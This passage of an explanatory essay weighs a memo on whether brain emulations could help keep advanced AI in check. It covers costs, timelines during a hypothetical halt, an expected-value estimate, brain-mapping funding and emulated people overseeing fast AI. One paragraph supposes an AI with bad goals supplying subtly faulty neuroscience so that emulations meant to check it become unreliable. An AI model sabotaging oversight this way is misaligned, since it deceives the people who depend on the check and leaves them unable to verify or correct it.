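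Price matters less if emulations are used to check AI rather than replace it. A government could afford ten emulated inspectors at $350 million each a year, or $3.5 billion a year in total. It would have to believe that ten copies of trusted people would catch problems that thousands of living experts with good AI tools would miss. There is little reason to believe this if the emulations run at close to human speed. There would be reason to believe it if they ran hundreds of times faster, because living experts couldn't keep up with a fast AI, but that would require much better hardware than anyone has now.

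### When would emulations matter?

According to the memo, emulations have no role if AI development continues. They might matter if the world recognised the danger from advanced AI, agreed to halt development, and used the AI it already had to finish the neuroscience. The memo estimates that building a first emulation would then take roughly a year. Finding the learning rules would take 3 to 12 months, partly because lab-grown neurons need 1 to 3 months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and the human scan 2 to 4 more.

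From there the author works out what $100 million spent on emulation today would achieve:

- There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in a way that nothing cheaper is, and a 10% chance that politics would then allow a halt. Together that makes 1%.
- If both hold, having emulations before the halt collapses would lower the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction by 10 percentage points.
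- The $100 million would bring emulations forward by 0.3 months.
- The chance that those 0.3 months decide whether emulations arrive in time is 0.3%.

Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of 0.0003 percentage points, or 0.003 points per billion dollars at the same rate.

The 0.3% comes from a simple model of how halts end. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulations take T months to build, finishing Δ months sooner makes the difference with a probability of about

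h × Δ × e^(−hT)

where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Haste is pointless if the halt never collapses and useless if it collapses at once. It helps most when the halt lasts on average as long as the emulations take to build, so that h = 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, the probability is then about 0.9%. The author cuts this to 0.3% because a halt is unlikely to be so well timed.

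The estimate is most sensitive to two things. One is the 1% chance that emulations are useful and a halt happens, which is the product of two 10% guesses. Raising each guess to 50% would make the money 25 times as valuable. The memo doesn't rule that out, but its arguments about price and trust make a 50% chance of usefulness hard to defend.

The other is the ratio of Δ to T, the share of the building time that money can save. The memo makes it tiny because it assumes that advanced AI will redo most of what neuroscientists do before it arrives. It supposes that everything the field achieves in the next five years would save just one month, and that $100 million would pay for 30% of that progress. That assumption fits a halt that begins after AI can do most of the science. If AI were halted at today's level, emulation would probably take decades, and work done early would still be needed.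 If early funding then cut the building time by a quarter, the chance that it made the difference could reach about 10%, over 30 times the memo's figure. Shortening a programme that long would cost billions, so the chance per dollar would rise by less than that.

In the memo's scenario, people would also have to decide whether to trust an AI advanced enough to work out the brain's learning rules in a few months. An AI with bad goals could supply rules that made the emulation subtly unreliable, and people relying on the emulation's judgement would find it hard to tell. Emulations built this way would provide an independent check on AI only if humans could verify the neuroscience for themselves.

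### What should anyone fund now?

By the memo's estimates, a $10 million investment would do five times as much good per dollar as $100 million and 30 times as much as $1 billion, because the field has too few people and laboratories to use a lot of money quickly. The author thinks $10 million might be worth spending, but not $1 billion.

Brain maps could be useful for AI even if no emulation ever runs. Marblestone and Payne propose a five-year, $150 million programme to map the whole brains of five small mammals: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose animals with very different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories fiercely and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing the animals' reward circuits might show how evolution makes a learning brain care about others. Developers could then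 use a similar design in the reward signals that train AI.

It is unknown whether the design would transfer. A mole-rat's reward circuits evolved alongside its body and senses, and language models have neither. The programme would also take five years, which is a long time at AI's present pace, though the first complete mouse map would be due after two. But it has two advantages over paying for emulation. The maps would help with research into autism and depression even if AI developers learned nothing from them, and they carry less of the danger from partial emulations if Byrnes is right about what a map reveals. If the net-harm essay is right, however, the programme could still help someone rebuild a mouse's cortex.

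### What role would remain after advanced AI?

Emulations will come too late to protect anyone if advanced AI arrives first and turns out badly. If it turns out well, AI could do the remaining neuroscience and make emulation much cheaper. In the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan, one participant mentions that many people think helping humans upload is what a friendly superintelligence ought to be for. People would then want emulation so they could live longer or think faster, rather than for protection from AI.

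Emulated people might still serve as a reference for human values. A society deciding what to do with its new powers could ask emulations of many different people to spend subjective decades thinking about it. The 2026 memo argues that this probably wouldn't help in time for the early decisions, since long reflection is the hardest thing to emulate faithfully and to test. Living people can also answer questions now, and AI trained on human writing already has a detailed picture of what people care about. These substitutes are good enough for most purposes, but they are weaker for learning what a person would come to believe after fifty years of thought, because living people can't tell us that in an interview.

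Fast emulations could also have a lasting use in overseeing AI. Once AI systems make decisions too quickly for living people to follow, humans could stay involved only by trusting AI to summarise the decisions or by having some people think as fast as the AI does. Emulated people running on hardware thousands of times more efficient than today's could sit on the committees that approve those decisions, then slow down to explain them to everyone else.
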